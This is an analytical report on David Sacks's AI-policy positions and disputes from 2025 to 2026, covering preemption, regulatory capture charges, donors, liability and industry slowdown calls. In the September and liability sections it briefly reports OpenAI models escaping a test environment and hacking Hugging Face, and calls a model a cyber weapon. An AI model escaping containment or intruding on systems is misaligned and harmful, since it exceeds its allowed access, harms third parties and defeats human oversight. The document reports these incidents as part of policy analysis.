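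The leading bill in Congress differs considerably from the one Sacks proposed. It began as a bipartisan draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But it would create federal duties on the same subjects, including independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, called for states to keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January, so a bill that removes state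 rules without replacing them has little chance of passing.

### The "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex"

The campaign to question the motives behind warnings about AI began in spring 2025 with an episode of *All-In*. The hosts said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising. They also accused the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good, of disguising a funded campaign as a grassroots one. They thought the aim was global government control of computing power, which would then spread left-wing values through AI. Their evidence included donations by Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, and Anthropic's hiring of several officials from the Biden administration.

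Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had hired Republican-aligned policy staff too, that it was not asking for a pause in AI development (which would badly damage its business), and that Amodei had written at length about the need to beat China. He added that people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction are mostly different groups, and that the hosts were using each to discredit the other. His summary of the episode does not distinguish between the speakers.

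According to Mowshowitz, the hosts also agreed several times that existential risk is real. One put the chance of China winning the AI race at 30 percent and thought existential risk was less likely. In 2024, before joining the government, Sacks called AGI "a potential successor species" and said there was something unsettling about OpenAI's declared mission to create it.

Sacks made the accusation in his own name when Barack Obama shared articles about AI and jobs, writing on X that this was "part of an influence operation" paid for by effective altruist billionaires. He warned readers against a campaign by the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", though he said it was fine to be concerned about such a transformational technology. Obama had called for public discussion of how to maximize AI's benefits and limit its harms.

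### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of AI. Sacks replied that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to one's own advantage. Sacks claimed that Anthropic spread fear to win laws that would overwhelm smaller companies with paperwork. The evidence for this claim was Anthropic's support for SB 53, which no other major AI company had endorsed.

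SB 53's thresholds are a serious problem for this theory, because the law imposes its main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempts almost all the companies that Anthropic was supposedly trying to crush. Amodei made this point in a public statement a week later. He also said that Anthropic had long preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

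A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. The major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring them put little extra burden on Anthropic, and a company that markets itself as careful benefits when rivals have to show how careful they are. That is an ordinary business interest, and Clark could still have meant what he wrote. Zeff, who had heard Clark give the essay as a speech, thought it sounded genuine and remarked that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve antagonizing the federal government.

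The attacks also worried people outside Anthropic. Many leaders of safety groups would speak to Zeff only anonymously, to protect their organisations from retaliation. OpenAI had recently sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticised it.

### The $1 billion and the polls

In November Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion, citing the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. As Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange,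 FTX. By her count these donors had given more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, was by far the largest source.

It is fair to point out that a handful of donors pay for much of the field. All three men, Bankman-Fried through FTX, were also early investors in Anthropic. But the $1 billion that Sacks called "propaganda money" covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research on making AI systems safe. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said the groups were much more fragmented than Sacks claimed, and that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

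Sacks cited a survey as evidence that the money had worked. It found that 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways that could explain the gap. Sacks himself said two months later that optimism was generally much lower in Western countries, which suggests a broader cause than an American publicity campaign.

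What Americans worry about is more informative. Zeff cites a Pew study in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and another in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks. If the donors spent $1 billion to make people afraid of a godlike AI, they had little success. Sacks could answer that warnings about jobs belong to the same campaign, but people who have seen an employer cut staff or a child cheat on homework have their own reasons to be uneasy.

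At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, Sacks warned that a "fit of pessimism" could be a self-inflicted injury. He feared that with 1,200 state AI laws "we could lose the AI race", according to Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. That figure is close to the number of bills that states had proposed, most of which never become law. Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt the construction of data centres also worried him. A halt would slow AI more directly than a reporting requirement, because a company can file a report and keep training, but it needs data centres to train in. DeSantis wanted limits on data centres too. Sacks had, however, promised Hewitt that he would leave local decisions about them alone.

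### Sacks's own investments

On 30 November 2025, less than three weeks after Roytburg's article on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", *The New York Times* published a story questioning Sacks's motives. According to Gizmodo (2025), it reported that he held more than 430 investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies while shaping policy on both, had given technology executives unusual access to the White House and had tried to profit from his position. Sacks called the story a "hoax", published his lawyer's letter to the newspaper and said its reporters had kept changing their accusations as he refuted them.

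Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both had much to gain from Sacks's policies, were among the technology leaders who defended him. Dan Primack of Axios, who had less at stake, called the report a "nothingburger". He argued that Sacks's positions were consistent with what Sacks had always believed, and that almost any active venture capitalist would own companies affected by AI policy. Gizmodo replied that the government did not have to give the job to a venture capitalist.

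Sacks's arguments about China and state laws could be right despite his investments, as Anthropic's warnings could be despite its revenue. But Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have to persuade officials to act, whereas Sacks was an official, and the December order required agencies to consult him on which state laws to challenge. He was originally supposed to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings, but in 2025 the White House granted him two conflict-of-interest waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, which let him work on such matters despite the investments he still held.

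## Out of the post: Sacks and the AI alarms of 2026 (March to December 2026)

Sacks left the White House post in late March 2026, after about fourteen months. He said, first to Bloomberg TV, that he had used up his 130 days as a special government employee. An administration official confirmed his departure on 26 March, according to Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026).

He stayed on as co-chair of PCAST with Michael Kratsios. Its other members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The council only gives advice, and Sacks no longer had a formal say over which state AI laws to challenge. He still had the podcast, and reporters still called him for the Trump view of AI.

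### June: "the new climate change" and a cyber weapon

By June the administration was treating the most capable models as a security problem. Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before releasing them widely. That month the administration also temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic.

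The voluntary framework was close to what Sacks had already endorsed, since the AI Action Plan called for testing frontier models in partnership with their developers. The limits on Fable 5 are much harder to reconcile with his theory that America wins by getting other countries to use its technology. The limits partly prompted the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Britain says it is reducing its dependence with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for its own AI industry. Sacks had warned of something like this in 2025, when he argued that restrictions drive customers elsewhere.

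In early June he told the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow that AI had "become the new climate change", meaning a supposedly imminent catastrophe that people used to justify government intervention. He saw "very little evidence" that such a catastrophe was coming, and thought the alarm was close to a "moral panic". He thought America could lose the AI race to China if Washington created "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, because America was only six to nine months ahead and every month counted.

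But he also conceded that some frontier models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", six months after telling radio listeners that a chatbot was like a better web search. He said he was "open to evidence" and that the government should act if there was a real problem, though not in a "knee-jerk way".

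The concession is awkward when combined with his estimate that Chinese companies are six to nine months behind American ones. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so if he is right, a model with Mythos's abilities could be free to download between December 2026 and March 2027. Sacks could reply that holding back American models would not prevent this, and that American companies should use the time to find and fix weaknesses in their software. That is a reasonable plan, but it requires somebody to find out what the models can do before they spread, which is the purpose of testing them before release.

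In the same interview, he cited the 172,000 jobs the economy added in May as evidence against an AI "job apocalypse" and said that "a lot of that is because of AI". One month's figure is weak evidence either way.

### Who should own the companies

A few days before the Fox interview, Sacks had written about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of each big AI company. Sanders wanted the public to share the profits and the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm Americans. Sacks opposed the bill but understood its appeal, even to conservatives. He blamed the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who he thought had frightened people with forecasts of mass job loss and were now backing away from them. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could "almost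 support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax".

His objection came from the Orwellian fear he had described in 2025. A government that owns AI companies can directly influence the answers people get from their models. Sacks warned that a "corporate-government fusion" was already under way, and said America would not really win if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system, in which access to services depends on approved behaviour.

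Hours later Trump spoke warmly about a "partnership" in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI executives about the government acquiring shares, and Sam Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. The version under discussion was milder than Sanders's, because companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the returns might go to households as dividends. Still, Sacks publicly warned against government ownership on the same day that Trump said he liked a form of it.

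### Open models and the "DMV for AI"

Over the summer Sacks concentrated on defending open-weight models. Some critics wanted to label Chinese ones as tainted by stolen intellectual property. On *All-In* in July, Sacks said such a label would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, which had both further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. He argued that once an American company runs such a model on its own machines, no data goes back to China and it is "not a Chinese model anymore".

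He is right about the data, but in 2025 he had measured success by whose technology the world builds on, and here American companies were building on China's. He had also worried that Chinese models would spread Chinese values, and further training may not remove what a model learned earlier. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees took a harder line, calling the adoption of Chinese models a security risk that they wanted to keep out of federal contract work, The Record reported.

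The August exchange with Dario Amodei began on *All-In*. Gavin Baker, an investor, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI.

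Amodei answered in a long post on X. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians saw all regulation as capture, while many other people saw it as a check on corporate power. He found both views too simple because the effect of regulation depends on what the rules say. Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies, including itself, and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. But he thought AI tended to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing power, and that open models only partly solved this. He thought the public was distrustful because the industry had not yet delivered on its big promises.

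Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for testing and approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

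Exempting small companies is a good answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but the companies racing China would still have to wait for review. How much the wait would set them back depends on what has to stop. If a company must halt training while the government tests its model, a three-month review uses up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. If only the release has to wait, the company can keep working on its next model, and loses revenue and user feedback but little research time.

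Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, thinks Sacks offered a false choice. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He accepts that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the public is clearly better off with food safety laws. China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, and America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

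The restaurant comparison is the weakest of these. Inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a frontier model is safe. Opening a restaurant a month late also doesn't set the United States back in its competition with China. The car comparison is better because cars are regulated without needing government approval before sale. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if the vehicles turn out to be defective.

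Later in August, Sacks called the proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" on *All-In*, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks expected an industry body to start with voluntary standards and testing, which Congress would later make compulsory. Regulators would then demand the same of open and closed models. Developers of open models cannot monitor how people use them or recall downloaded copies, so he argued that these developers would fail and the government would have "shut off" open models without deciding to ban them.

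Voluntary standards do often become law, and a rule that assumes central control would unintentionally exclude open models. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for them. But Sacks's point that "you can't roll it back" is also the main reason to test an open model thoroughly before its release.

### September: the resignation and the call to slow down

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI in a post on X of "gambling with our lives". He said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. X counted more than 100 million views of the post within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, who had sponsored the moratorium on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell".

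Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later, at a Politico event, he described a "fear-mongering playbook" that advocacy groups and the media had used "over and over again". He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

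Advocacy groups may well have helped the post spread, but Anthropic would be a strange organizer, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, backed Coxon's account and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed the account. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

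Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives a more mundane explanation for the post's reach. Most Americans had turned against new data centres since the spring, so the warning reached people who were already angry with the industry. Lichtenberg adds that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Sacks could therefore reasonably discount the post's 100 million views as evidence of danger. The opinions of the people who build the systems are better evidence, and he needed to answer them with more than a suspicion about who was behind the post.

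That weekend Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Amodei promised that Anthropic would take some steps on its own and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies wanted an exemption that would let them discuss a joint slowdown.

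Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. They were the frontier, he wrote, and the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". But he told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also questioned METR's independence, although METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reporting, which counts in favour of its independence.

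His advice posed a legal problem, because an agreement between the leading companies not to build a product is very close to what antitrust law forbids. About a week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit may fail, but the legal risk the companies raised was real.

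A company that slows down alone avoids this problem but may achieve little. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### Responsibility without a regulator

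Sacks's alternative to an approval process was product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product for the harm it causes. At the Politico event, he said that developers must ensure their products are safe and would be "liable" if problems arose. He saw no need for new regulation, according to Rozen (2026) in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. He agreed with Lina Khan, Joe Biden's FTC chair, who had warned that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases. Josh Marshall, who plainly dislikes Sacks, also called liability a key issue in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, arguing that technology companies have for decades left other people to pay for the harm they cause.

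Liability has advantages. Companies don't have to wait for approval, it covers risks that no regulator thought of, and it gives the company that knows most about a model a reason to look for its faults. Sacks was also right that an approval process can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. But the next year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over an approved drug. Congress could therefore write an AI law that kept liability alongside approval.

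But liability works worst for the largest harms, and there could be no lawsuits at all after human extinction. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, and a company that had to pay for all of it would spend up to that much to remove the danger. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, however, and it cannot lose more than it is worth. Its own expected loss is less than $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would justify spending less than a tenth as much on prevention.

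Product liability also doesn't clearly cover a model that nobody has bought. OpenAI's models were in a research environment, not on the market, when they broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July. A victim of such a hack might sue for negligence or rely on laws against computer intrusion. The risk from internal use grows as companies withhold their best models from release.

The policy also conflicts with two of Sacks's own positions. American product liability is mostly state law, and his March proposal would shield developers from state penalties for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on Congress's wording, this could block a lawsuit by the victims of a cyberattack that a criminal carried out with a model's help. Liability could also be harsher on open models than the standards he feared, because their developers would be liable for software they could no longer fix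 or withdraw.

From 9 December the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as Europe reaching Sacks's conclusion before he did. But the EU will have liability in addition to its AI Act, which regulates AI directly, while Sacks wanted liability instead of an approval process.

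Sacks did, however, tell Bloomberg on 14 September that the United States should have some standards for transparency and audits, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). This was a notable change from three weeks earlier, when he had warned that voluntary standards were a Trojan horse. SB 53 already requires transparency, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. But two days after the interview, he said again that no new regulation was needed. He may have meant that standards could exist without a new agency, but an audit that a company can refuse adds little to voluntary testing.

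In the same interview he called the AI industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is true, the industry no longer has the five-way rivalry that was part of his reply to the doomers in 2025, and it has lost much of what he thought would protect against an Orwellian dystopia. Given Google's models, though, "duopoly" is probably an exaggeration. After a summer in which AI systems had hacked a real company, he still thought that fears of catastrophe were overblown.

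### Sacks and the president since September

On 14 September, a day or two after Sacks's post about the cartel, Trump called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, promised to form an "AI Force" and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Trump went further than Sacks, who opposed an industry-wide slowdown but had told individual companies to slow down if they thought it necessary.

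It is hard to tell whether Sacks was leading Trump or following him. Rozen describes Sacks as echoing the president, whereas Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, names the president's policy after Sacks's podcast and calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". Sacks had argued against AI regulation for more than a year before Trump's posts, so he probably supplied many of the arguments, which he did not need an office to do. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

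The new job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 4 October Trump announced that Clayton would lead the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. Intelligence chiefs normally look for threats, so the appointment suggests that Trump took the security risks more seriously than his talk of a hoax implied. In *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems* (2026), published before the announcement, Semafor's Ashley Gold doubted that a new adviser would make much difference to the argument over safety.

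In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Sacks had told Kudlow roughly the same thing in June. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, the president told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".
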